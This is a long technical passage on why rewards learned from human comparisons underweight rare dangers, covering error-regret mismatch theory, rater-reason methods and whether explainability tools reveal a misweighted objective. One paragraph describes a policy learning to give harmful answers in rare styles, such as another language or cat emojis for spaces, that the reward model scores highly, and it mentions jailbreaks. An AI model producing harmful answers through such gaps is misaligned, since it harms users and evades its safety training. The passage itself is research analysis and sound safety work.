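How often people choose one answer over another doesn't reliably show how strongly they prefer it, though defenders of the standard method can argue that a reward model learns strength of preference this way. Whitfill and Slocum give two examples in response. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. People make both choices nearly 100% of the time, so the formula treats the two improvements as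 equally important. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, which can't show how often people would choose each side. The reward model therefore has to rely on similar pairs, and there are few of those for rare dangers.

The theorem shows that no method is right for every possible developer. A particular reward model may still have roughly the right priorities, but the comparisons alone could not show that it does.

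#### When people compare outcomes instead of risks

Hidden risks add a further difficulty. Suppose people watch pairs of clips from the same hidden crossing, with the vehicle at full speed in one clip and slowing in the other. In 99,999 of 100,000 pairs, nobody steps out and people choose the faster drive. In the remaining pair, the fast vehicle hits someone and people choose the slower drive.

If the reward model scores the approach to the van before anyone can know how the pass will end, it has to fit a 99.999% preference for the fast approach. The best fit puts the fast approach ahead by $\ln 99{,}999$, or about 11.5 units. The intended reward puts the slow approach ahead by 9 units. The learned reward therefore favours the wrong action, even though the answers were honest and consistent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023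 survey, describes the general problem that people's choices can favour one option even when the other has the higher expected reward.

A developer can avoid this by asking about the risk itself. Suppose a person can either slow down or save the time and accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting someone. If they slow down, they must consider a collision worse than 100,000 delays. If they would accept a 1 in 10 million chance, they must consider a collision less bad than 10 million delays. More questions narrow the range around the risk at which the person is indifferent, and that risk directly gives the penalty for a collision.

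Asking people to choose between lotteries works only if they weigh small probabilities in proportion to their size, as in an expected return. Few people have any feeling for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, so their answers may depend heavily on the wording. Whitfill and Slocum mention this method only as future work.

#### Asking how much better

Researchers have also asked people how strongly they prefer one option over another. The *Open Problems* survey describes a slider for marking the strength of each preference, and says that numerical feedback can express more than a comparison. The usual objection is that people find it hard to put a number on quality and use the scale differently.

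Whitfill and Slocum used money to measure how strongly people prefer one chatbot answer to another. Five people judged each of more than 25,000 pairs of answers and stated how much of a fixed budget they would pay to get the better one. This took them roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. Whitfill and Slocum then trained a model to fit the stated amounts instead of the choices.

In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods gave different results, training on amounts selected the preferred model 92% of the time and training on choices did so 33% of the time.

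Training on real data brought smaller gains. Both methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (52% against 51%), but weighting each case by the stated amount widened the gap to 57% against 53%. Training on choices did better on style. As one would hope, the new method gave up some minor improvements for more important ones.

None of these tests involved rare dangers, and no money changed hands. The stated amounts cover a modest range. In two randomly chosen examples, people offered 6.34 for a proper answer instead of an error message and 0.13 for a slightly more formal and informative answer, a ratio of about 50 to 1. Someone dividing a fixed budget among many items is unlikely to express a ratio of a million to one.

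### Where training takes the policy

A learned reward can also fail when training takes the policy into unfamiliar situations. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty addresses this problem. If the clips come from careful drivers, almost none show a vehicle passing a parked van at full speed, so the reward for a policy that tries this is based on very little evidence.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem in an ICML paper. They call it *error-regret mismatch*, which occurs when a reward model has a low average error on its data but the best policy under that model has high regret. In ordinary machine learning, a model that does well on enough training data will probably do well on new data from the same source. Reward learning lacks this guarantee because the trained policy changes which situations occur.

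#### What would make the data safe

The analysis treats the training data as a probability distribution $D$ over pairs of a state and an action. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\hat R$ for the learned one, and "range" for the difference between the largest and smallest value of a function. The first condition is that the average error on the data, as a fraction of the range of the true reward, is at most some small number $\epsilon$:

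$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\text{range } R}\right]\le \epsilon.$$

The second condition is that the policy $\hat\pi$ is optimal under $\hat R$. In a variant of this condition, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy is subtracted from the reward, as is usual in training language models.

Regret here runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected true return of a policy, it is

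$$\text{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}.$$

A data distribution is *safe* for a permitted regret $L$ if the policy's regret is below $L$ for every reward model and policy that meet the two conditions. This standard is strict, since one bad reward model with a low average error is enough to make the data unsafe.

The first theorem shows that if $D$ gives every state-action pair some probability, however small, then for any permitted regret above zero, there is an average error low enough to make $D$ safe. As the average error approaches zero, the learned reward must approach the true one everywhere, and eventually the two have the same best policies. With the penalty for leaving the reference policy, a similar theorem guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best choice under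 the penalised true reward.

#### How small the error must be

Fluri and colleagues also calculated how low the error has to be. The data are safe if

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range } J}{\text{range } R}\cdot\min_{(s,a)}D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The important term is the minimum, which is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data.

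Take the most favourable case for the developer. The product of $(1-\gamma)$ and range $J$ over range $R$ can never exceed 1, because a policy's discounted return is at most the largest reward divided by $(1-\gamma)$ and at least the smallest reward divided by it. Set the product to 1, permit a regret of 0.1, and suppose that the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million. Then

$$\epsilon < \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\times 10^{-6}\times 0.1\approx 7\times 10^{-8}.$$

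The average error must stay below about 7 parts in 100 million of the reward's range. The bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt 2$, so a better proof could raise this limit to at most about 10 parts in 100 million.

The requirement is so strict because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare pair is large. If all the error falls on a pair with a probability of one in a million, an average error of 7 parts in 100 million allows an error of 7% of the range on that pair. An average error of 0.1%, which sounds low, would allow an error of 1,000 times the range.

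A permitted regret of 0.1 may also be far too lenient where the worst outcomes are catastrophic, because regret is measured relative to the worst possible policy. Suppose the worst policy for the delivery vehicle would hit someone on every pass and lose about a million units each time, compared with 9 for a vehicle that never slows at hidden crossings. The vehicle that never slows would then have a regret of about 1 in 100,000, well within the limit. To rule it out, the developer would have to lower $L$ by a factor of about 10,000, which would shrink the permitted error by the same factor.

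#### When the data are unsafe

Developers cannot keep reducing the error indefinitely, so the case where $\epsilon$ is fixed matters more in practice. Fluri and colleagues show that the data are unsafe in this case whenever there is a policy with a regret of at least $L$ whose state-action pairs have a total probability below $\epsilon$ in the data. The learned reward can equal the true one everywhere except on those pairs, where it is very high. The average error stays low because the pairs rarely occur in the data, but the bad policy is the best one under the learned reward. A similar theorem covers training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, although the bad policy must then be even rarer in the data.

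For example, a developer might train a chatbot's reward model to score refusals highly when users ask for something dangerous, such as how to build a bomb, and to score harmful answers low. But a harmful answer can come in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be very rare in the training data. The reward model can give harmful answers in that style a high score without noticeably increasing training error, and the policy may learn to answer in that style.

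Adding examples of the cat emoji would fix only that style. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies and no two of them share a state-action pair, every data distribution is unsafe. With a permitted error of 1%, 100 such policies are enough. The probabilities in the data add up to 1, so at least one of the 100 policies gets 1% or less. Fluri and colleagues think harmful answer styles may well satisfy this condition.

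The same problem can arise in the usual way of training language models, where the reference model writes the answers that people compare and a penalty keeps the new policy close to the reference model. The data are still unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. The researchers expect real models to meet this condition because language models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of all possible answers.

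The exact test for training without the penalty is a list of linear inequalities that a data distribution must satisfy. Computing the list requires knowing the true reward function and how the environment responds to each action. A developer who knew the true reward would have little use for a learned one, and the test could be applied only to toy examples.

#### How much a worst case proves

These results concern whether any reward model with low error can lead to a bad policy, not how likely that is. The analysis treats the learning procedure as a black box and does not cover whether training a neural network would ever produce such a reward model. The paper acknowledges that deep learning often does much better than its worst case, and calls its results "weak evidence" that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

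They leave open whether error-regret mismatch causes failures seen in practice, such as *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They also leave open whether other learning methods tend to avoid the worst reward models.

A low average error on held-out comparisons is not enough for a developer to justify trusting a reward function. The developer also needs either some reason to think that the reward model generalises well to the rare pairs, or direct tests on them.

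### A shared safety preference that survived imbalance

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied groups of raters who want different things but all dislike the same dangers. One rater may want a simulated robot to run forwards and another backwards, but both want it to stay below a speed limit.

In their model, each rater's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part that subtracts a penalty $K$ for every unsafe step. If $K$ is more than twice the length of a clip times the largest personal reward per step, every rater prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one. They prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from these raters will also score every safe clip above every unsafe one. The proof uses an earlier result that a reward model of this kind ranks behaviours by how often they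 win comparisons with the alternatives, averaged over the raters. If all the raters agree about a pair, changing how much data each rater contributes cannot reverse the order.

The experiments tested an imbalance between raters in which one rater's goal supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. In both tasks examined, the learned reward still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, reflecting a concern for safety that the raters shared. But it overrated the majority's goal, so the minority lost influence.

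It survived even though the penalty was smaller than the theorem requires. In a task called Run, a ball must roll at a target speed without crossing two boundaries. The clips last 64 steps and the personal reward is at most 1 per step, so the theorem requires a penalty above 128. The experiments used a penalty of 10 because larger penalties made it much harder for the simulated agents to explore.

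But a learned reward can have the right order and still give the wrong trade-off. Lin and Brown added the learned reward to the reward for a new task and varied the weight between the two. With a low weight on the learned reward, the policy did the task well but often behaved unsafely. With a high weight, it was safe but did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's goal. When the raters contributed equally, the policies committed 35% as many safety violations, averaged over all the weights, as a policy trained on the task alone. Under the tenfold imbalance, they committed 45% as many.

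Their own method avoids choosing a weight. It first learns a set of skills, each following the preferences of some part of the crowd, and then trains a second policy to choose among these skills for the new task. The combination is fairly safe because every skill is. Violations fell to between 2% and 4% of the level when training on the task alone, with or without the imbalance, and task performance was above 90% of that of a method with access to the true safety reward.

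All this holds under favourable conditions. The imbalance was in the raters' goals, while dangerous behaviour was common in the data because the researchers deliberately generated the clips with agents that ignored safety for the first half of their training. The raters were also simulated and shared exactly the same safety standard. When the researchers flipped some answers at random, safety got worse but task performance hardly changed. Reducing the number of comparisons also hurt safety more than performance. The study shows that a majority with other interests does not always override a safety preference, but it did not test a danger that appears in 0.1% of the comparisons.

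### Asking raters for their reasons

A comparison would be more informative if people also explained it. The standard method gives the same label to "I prefer the first drive because the second one was dangerous" and "I prefer the first drive because it was a little quicker", but Kazantzidis and colleagues labelled them differently.

They worked with a racing game in which a car should cover as much track as possible without driving onto the grass. They first trained a *world model*, a neural network that imitates the game, on 600 recorded episodes. A person then drove inside this imitation for about five minutes, sometimes properly and sometimes making deliberate mistakes. This produced examples of unsafe driving without risking the car in the actual game, which stands in for a real car.

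A rater then saw pairs of short clips and said whether each was safe. If only one was safe, the method automatically preferred it and gave it a label of 1, meaning complete confidence. If both were safe, the rater chose between them, and the preferred clip got a label of 0.75. Ties and pairs of unsafe clips got 0.5. The reward model learned to predict these labels instead of plain wins and losses.

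Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model needs a score gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, to predict a probability of 0.75. To predict a probability of 1, it needs as large a gap as possible. The labels therefore add some information about magnitude, because they keep the gap small for ordinary preferences and let it grow for safety preferences, though they do not determine how large the penalty for a danger should be. The paper offers a proof that the method prioritises safety, but the proof shows only that safety labels have a stronger effect on the reward model while its predictions are uncertain. It does not guarantee that the trained policy will prioritise safety.

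After 500 comparisons, the car trained on preferences with reasons drove onto the grass significantly less often than cars trained on plain preferences. It slowed down in turns, where the others sometimes slid off, but it covered less track than the best of the others, a car trained on preferences that allowed ties. Each comparison took 7.9 seconds with reasons, against 7.4 for preferences with ties. When a second person labelled all the comparisons, the resulting car never touched the grass in the ten test runs.

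The researchers also corrupted some of the answers. Changing 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little damage, because those answers could move the label only between 0.25 and 0.75. Wrong answers about unsafe clips did much more harm. The method showed some resistance when up to 10% of these answers were wrong, but it broke down beyond 15%. The two human labellers disagreed on only 2% of these answers, so there was some margin in this game, but the margin would be smaller for hazards that are harder to recognise.

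The benefit was less clear in a harder version of the game that added potholes and other cars. With potholes alone, giving safety reasons more weight than other reasons improved safety. With all three hazards, the extra weight reduced collisions with cars but increased driving on grass and into potholes. Lowering the weight of one hazard could also make another worse. When the car did less to avoid other cars, collisions pushed it into potholes more often.

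Dangers were common in this study because the driver had made mistakes on purpose. Of 600 pairs that both people reviewed, 325 contained at least one unsafe clip. Raters' reasons can increase the influence of the dangerous examples in a dataset, but someone still has to supply those examples.

Asking raters whether each drive was safe could also help with a hidden crossing, because a rater may notice that the vehicle passed a van at full speed and mark the clip as unsafe even though nobody stepped out. This depends on raters noticing hazards that stay out of sight, which Kazantzidis and colleagues did not test.

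### Strengthening the parts of a model that handle rare cases

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes to repair the reward model's internal workings. A *circuit* is a group of units in a neural network that together perform some function. Liu's earlier work reported that language models process rare words with units that respond especially to them. Liu assumes that reward models likewise have circuits for rare kinds of preference, and that these circuits score unreliably because they receive so little training.

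The method would begin by comparing each unit's average activity on rare and common cases. Units whose activity differs strongly are candidates, and units that tend to be active together on rare cases form a circuit. To confirm that a circuit matters, a researcher changes its activity and checks whether the reward changes. The method then rates each circuit's vulnerability based on whether it responds consistently to similar cases, how much a small disturbance changes the reward, and what share of the rare cases activates it.

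Training would then concentrate on the vulnerable circuits. Liu suggests generating new examples that activate them, penalising erratic responses, gradually giving rare cases more weight, and combining several reward models with different strengths. The paper also gives an upper limit on how much larger the error on rare cases can be than the error on common ones. One part of that limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rare examples, so making it ten times smaller would take 100 times as many.

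Liu reports no experiments, gives no proof of the error limit, and only hypothesizes that reward models contain such circuits. Liu acknowledges that circuits may overlap or change and the analysis may require too much computation for the largest models. The first step also needs a sample of rare cases to compare with the common ones, so the method could at best improve how a reward model handles dangers the developer already has examples of.

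## Why an accurate explanation can leave a wrong reward unnoticed

Collecting more dangerous examples, or giving them more weight, helps only if the developer already suspects which danger the reward underrates. Explanations of the trained policy might raise that suspicion. Suppose the delivery vehicle passes a parked van at full speed. The standard explanation methods can explain this accurately, but most of the explanations make the choice look reasonable.

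### Reward decomposition

Many policies choose by comparing *action values*. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. It is a single number, so it does not show whether an action scores well because it saves time or because it avoids a crash. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore split the reward into named types and train a network to predict the return from each type $c$ separately. The total reward is the sum of the types, so the action value is the sum of the predictions:

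$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

To explain why a policy prefers one action to another, they subtract the second action's components from the first's. The result is a chart with one bar per reward type, positive where that type favours the chosen action and negative where it counts against it. At the hidden crossing, the bars for keeping speed rather than slowing would be:

| Reward used in training | Time bar | Collision bar | Total |
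|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (penalty of 1,000,000) | +1 | −10 | −9 |
| Learned (penalty of 10,000) | +1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| No term for collisions | +1 | No bar | +1 |

The developer has only the learned reward, so the chart shows a tall bar for time saved beside a short one for collision risk. The chart describes that reward correctly, and driving on looks sensible. If the reward had no term for collisions, the chart would contain nothing to object to. A reward that counts only pedestrians the sensors detect may be even harder to catch, because its chart does have a collision bar, but the bar is at zero when the sensors miss someone.

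A chart can also lack a bar for a term that the reward does contain. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) trained three simulated highway drivers with rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and a penalty of 3 for a collision. Their charts had bars only for the three positive rewards. One driver's reward for high speed was 8, more than the penalty for a crash, although a crash also ended the run and all further reward. The study didn't need a bar for collisions, because it asked people only which of the positive rewards each driver preferred. But the charts couldn't show how a driver traded speed against crashes.

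Charts with many bars are hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and then the smallest set of disadvantages that would outweigh those advantages if any one of them were removed. Suppose the delivery vehicle's reward also subtracts 0.3 units for the extra noise of passing at speed. Saved time alone outweighs both disadvantages, so the explanation needs only one disadvantage, and the method selects the larger, which is noise. The explanation omits the collision risk because the learned reward gives it so little weight.

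The bars can also be wrong. In one older training method, each component learns as if it alone would choose every later action. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall, because its "gold" component predicted gold that the policy never collected. They avoid this by updating every component for the action that the whole policy would take. They prove that the components then converge to the right values when the agent stores them in a table, but neural networks have no such guarantee. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. Once it had learned to land, its predictions for the crash penalty wavered around zero and sometimes became positive, which is impossible for a penalty. An error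 of that kind could easily exceed a collision bar of 0.1.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution takes a trained network and one state, and scores each part of the state by how much it affects the network's output. One method is to change part of the input and run the network again. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues did this for a strategy game in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They removed a tank from the map, for example, or turned a friendly object into an enemy, and coloured each object by how much the predicted reward changed. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to answer questions about policies, instead estimates Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding that feature to different combinations of the others.

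Suppose that removing the van from the image of the crossing lowers the estimated collision risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Under the learned reward, the expected collision penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and the map highlights the van. The developer learns that the vehicle detected the van and connected it with danger. Under the intended reward, the expected penalty would fall from 10 to 0.1, a change 100 times as large, but the map might look the same. Anderson and colleagues divided their maps by the largest score found for each type of reward, to make maps of different types comparable. Dividing the vehicle's collision map in this way would exactly cancel the effect of the penalty's size.

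The features that an explanation marks as important also depend on which output is being explained. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with two features $S_1$ and $S_2$, an action $a$ between −1 and 1, and a reward of $100 S_2 + a S_1$. The best action depends only on the sign of $S_1$, but $S_2$ has far more effect on the action value. Attribution therefore marks $S_2$ as more important when applied to the action value, but $S_1$ when applied to the action.

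Removing the van changes the predicted value but not the action, because the vehicle keeps its speed either way. An attribution map for the action would therefore leave the van dark, which is a clue that something is wrong. But the van should also be dark if it stands where no pedestrian could be, so the developer has to know that the van should have affected the action here. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), the conclusions people draw from such maps are highly subjective.

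### Counterfactual states and outcomes

*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines a counterfactual state as one that differs as little as possible from the actual state but in which the policy chooses a different action. The method takes a game image, the policy and the alternative action. A generative network compresses the image into a short list of numbers, adjusts them until the policy chooses that action, and turns them back into a realistic image.

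Under the learned reward, the delivery vehicle slows only when the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the risk at the crossing. The most similar scene in which it would slow might be one where a ball rolls out from behind the van. The explanation "It would have slowed for a ball" is true and sounds like careful driving. It also means that the vehicle will not slow until a ball appears, but a developer would notice this only if they were already looking for the problem.

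Amitai and colleagues instead show the outcomes of actions. Their method makes the agent take its second-best action once, lets the policy continue for seven more steps, and plays a video of the result beside one of what the agent actually did. At the crossing, nearly all such pairs would show two uneventful drives. Amitai and colleagues also point out that an agent can often undo a single changed action, which leaves the two videos nearly identical.

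### Summaries of selected episodes

A *policy summary* shows the policy at work in a few situations instead of explaining one choice. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a method that *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used as a baseline. It runs the policy in simulation and gives each state an importance score, which is the difference between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

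The output is a set of short clips around the highest-scoring states. For a Pac-Man agent, Amir and Amir took five clips of 40 steps from 50 simulated games.

These scores come from the policy's own action values, so a wrong penalty distorts them. The delivery vehicle would get the following scores:

| Situation | Chance of a collision at full speed | Importance under the learned reward | Importance under the intended reward |
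|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view | 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 |
| Hidden crossing | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Open road | 1 in 10 million | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The intended reward makes the hidden crossing ten times as important as the open road, but the learned reward makes it slightly less important than the open road. A summary based on the learned reward would therefore mostly show pedestrians in plain view, for whom the vehicle brakes correctly. The developer would see competent driving and might never see the hidden crossing.

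A variant of the method compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary, so unusual states can remain even if they are less important. This could keep the hidden crossing in the summary if the similarity measure distinguishes it from other stretches of road.

### The reward supplies the terms

Before relying on an explanation, a careful developer would check that the bars add up to the difference in action value and that each prediction matches the reward the vehicle goes on to receive. MacGlashan and colleagues made the second check for their spacecraft and found that its predictions of the landing bonus were wrong after touchdown. The simulator gave the bonus many steps later, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. The predictions improved greatly when the researchers added a measure of how long the craft had been motionless.

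The delivery vehicle would satisfy both tests. Over enough passes at full speed, it would lose an average of 0.1 units per pass to collisions, as predicted. It would still satisfy them if the penalty were 1,000,000 or 1, because the same penalty determines both the prediction and the loss. The tests compare the explanation with the reward and the policy, but they never compare the reward with anything outside it.

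The same limit applies when software finds the components. *TalkToAgent* has a language model read the reward function's code, identify the components and rewrite the code to return each one separately. This saves the developer work, but the chart still won't show a consideration that the code leaves out.

A developer can add a term from outside. MacGlashan and colleagues keep each component's weight $w_i$ separate from its predicted value:

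$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a).$$

A component with a weight of zero has no effect on the policy, but the network can still learn to predict it. The developer could therefore have the network predict how often the vehicle passes a hidden pavement at full speed, and show that prediction as its own bar. If someone has thought of a consideration that the reward omits, this method makes it visible without changing the vehicle's behaviour.

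### Someone chooses the situations

Even a developer who knows exactly how large the penalty for a collision should be, and who would spot the error in any chart of a hidden crossing, has to be shown such a chart. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) showed people eight situations per simulated driver, selected either by importance or at random. If one in 1,000 of the delivery vehicle's decisions is at a hidden crossing, eight random decisions have a 0.8% chance of including one. The developer would need to see about 3,000 random decisions for a 95% chance of seeing a hidden crossing.

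Averaging over all the decisions does not help. Suppose the collision bar is −0.1 at hidden crossings, which make up about one decision in a thousand, and −0.001 everywhere else. Its average is −0.0011, close to the −0.001 it would be without any hidden crossings.

MacGlashan and colleagues measured the *influence* of each part of a reward, meaning how much the agent's action would change without it, while a simulated two-legged robot walked an obstacle course. The reward for moving forward had the most influence for nearly the whole run. The penalty for falling had the most at only two moments, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when an obstacle stopped it. An average over the run would have hidden those moments and suggested that the penalty hardly affected the robot's actions.

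Comparing two policies is a better way to find the crossing. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that importance-based summaries can make agents of very different ability look alike if they act similarly in the states that both rate as important. Its alternative finds states where two agents choose different actions and shows what each does next. If the developer trained a second vehicle with a penalty of 1,000,000, the two vehicles would choose differently wherever the risk lay between their indifference points, as it does at the hidden crossing. The developer would need a reason to train the second vehicle, and would still have to judge which of the two is right.

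### The reader supplies the standard

Even a complete chart of the right situation does not show whether the choice was right. Suppose another vehicle uses the intended penalty of 1,000,000 and passes a van where the actual risk is 1 in 10 million. Its chart also has bars of +1 and −0.1, and it is right to keep its speed. Because the two charts are identical, a reader cannot tell from them which decision was good and which was bad.

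Some methods explain actions in units that do not depend on the reward. Milani and colleagues describe explanations that give each action's probability of success. For the vehicle, this would be a 99.999% chance of passing without a collision at full speed, and a 100% chance if it slows down. This shows the risk, but most people would find 99.999% reassuring. For the fleet of 1,000 vehicles, the same risk means about one collision a day. People can judge that figure much more easily, but only because they already have a view about how many collisions are acceptable.

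In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) show people the states in which a policy's best action is much better than its average one, and rely on each person to compare these with their own idea of what is critical. In their example, a self-driving car treats stopping as critical at red lights and for pedestrians on a crosswalk, but not for a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. A passenger can discover this only by noticing that the situation is missing from the states shown. In a test with the video game Pong, omitting a critical state did not significantly lower people's stated trust in the policy.

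### When an explanation does expose the error

Explanations have exposed real problems, some of which would be hard to find by reading a reward function. Juozapaitis and colleagues studied another simulated spacecraft, which gained 100 points for a safe landing and lost 100 for a crash. Smaller *shaping* rewards encouraged it to approach the pad slowly and upright. The crash penalty was visible in the code, but the reward bars showed that it barely affected the craft's decisions, even near the ground. The shaping rewards for speed and distance determined them instead. This surprised the researchers, because they had a firm idea of what should matter just before landing. In Anderson and colleagues' study, only people who had seen reward bars noticed that the agent expected penalties it would not incur.

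For the delivery vehicle, the most useful change would be to show the risk and the penalty separately. From a bar of −0.1 alone, an expert can't tell whether the risk is small or the penalty is too low, but with both numbers, they can check each one. Converting the penalty into time also helps. If slowing down takes four seconds, a penalty of 10,000 makes hitting a person equivalent to 11 hours of delay, which few reviewers would accept. The intended penalty is equivalent to about 46 days, and some reviewers might object to that as well.

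The developer could then put the intended weight into the weighted sum and see the collision bar grow to −10, which reverses the preference. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that the predictions still describe the existing policy, so they do not show how a vehicle retrained with the new weight would behave elsewhere. They also warn that the predictions are the agent's estimates and may be false. If the vehicle underestimates the risk of a hidden pedestrian, the chart will contain the same error, and the developer will need accident records or a separate simulation to correct it.

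A counterfactual can expose a missing term more directly. The developer places a pedestrian in the road ahead and runs the policy again. If the vehicle still does not slow, something is badly wrong, but the test does not show whether the reward ignores pedestrians or the vehicle failed to detect this one. The vehicle with the penalty of 10,000 would pass because it slows for pedestrians in plain view. To expose its error, the developer would have to raise the risk in small steps, find that the vehicle starts slowing only at a risk of 1 in 10,000, and know that it should have slowed at 1 in 1,000,000.

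Showing the penalty for a collision also requires a reward with a separate term for collisions. A hand-written reward usually has one, but a reward model learned from comparisons typically gives only a single score, so the developer can't read a figure such as 10,000 from it. The developer must either build the model from named parts or use methods that examine the reward model itself.

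## Experiments on whether explanations reveal a wrong objective

The delivery vehicle example shows that people can miss a wrong penalty even when the explanation is accurate, but not how often they would. Researchers have studied related questions by training systems with a known goal or flaw, showing people explanations of those systems, and counting correct answers. None of these experiments used a system that gave the wrong weight to a rare danger. Each experiment's relevance to that problem depends on how often the goal or flaw affected the system's behavior and whether people knew what to look for.

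### Guessing an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent earned points for eating dots, and another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible. A third earned points for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

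One hundred people recruited online saw game situations, each with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and had to say which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Average rating of how well they understood the goal (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
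| A forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A feature attribution map for the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated their understanding almost equally high for the video and for the sentence, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. They said they were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, but only about 38% of those were correct. With the sentence, people who were very confident were right 21% of the time.

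The agent that tried to die is the most interesting for safety, because no designer would want that goal. People correctly identified the goal in 45 of 100 cases with the video. With the forecast, they did so in about half, probably because this was the only agent that expected negative rewards. With the attribution map, they most often answered that the agent's goal was to eat dots.

These results may understate what explanations can do for an expert. The participants were members of the public, some of whom said the task or the explanations were confusing, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. But the participants chose from a list that contained the right answer, which a developer who suspects nothing would not have. All four goals also affected the agents' play throughout the game, so the experiment did not measure how much harder it would be to find a goal that is rarely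 relevant.

Septon and colleagues obtained better results with reward decomposition. Their agents had the same types of reward but weighted them differently, which is closer to misweighting. After screening, 127 people judged agents in a highway simulation and 159 judged Pacman agents. Participants saw either videos or still images with a bar for each reward type. The researchers selected the situations either by importance or at random. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent gave more weight to, or that it weighted both equally.

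The reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games, while selecting important situations helped on its own only in Pacman. The bars helped a lot when people judged a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With the bars, people identified the larger reward 55% of the time when shown important situations and 44% when shown random ones. With videos alone, the figures were 26% and 18% respectively, both worse than guessing among three answers. As in the Ms. Pacman study, people's own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who saw the bars gave more correct answers than those who saw videos of important situations, but were no more confident or satisfied.

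This is good evidence that people can read relative weights from a chart when the rewards concern frequent events. The highway study did not test this for safety, because every driver had the same crash penalty and the charts had no bar for it. The Pacman study came closer, because the researchers cut the penalty for dying from the standard 10 points to 0.1 for two of the three agents, along with changing other weights. The delivery vehicle's collision penalty is too small by the same factor of 100. But the survey questions that Septon and colleagues published concern only pills and ghosts, so the results do not show whether anyone noticed that these agents had little reason to avoid dying.

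Even if people had noticed, they would still have had to judge whether the penalty was wrong. The participants did not have to do this, because their task was only to identify what each agent preferred.

### Finding a flaw that people know is there

Counterfactual states produced the clearest success. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens. They hid the ship from one agent, so it could not see its own position. That agent still scored about as well as the normal one, and its play showed little sign of the flaw. Some other flaws they tried were too obvious, such as letting an agent see only half the screen, which made it play only in that half.

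Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched both agents play a game. The researchers told them that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor and asked which one. The participants then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and marked which objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. After showing them a chart that added up their answers, the researchers asked again which agent had the malfunctioning sensor.

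Half of the participants, 30 people, saw counterfactual states, which are game images altered just enough to change the agent's action. In this group, 17 people picked out the flawed agent after the videos and 27 after the explanations. Nobody could name the flaw at first, but 60% could afterwards. The altered images were a good clue because the ship never moved in any of those made for the flawed agent.

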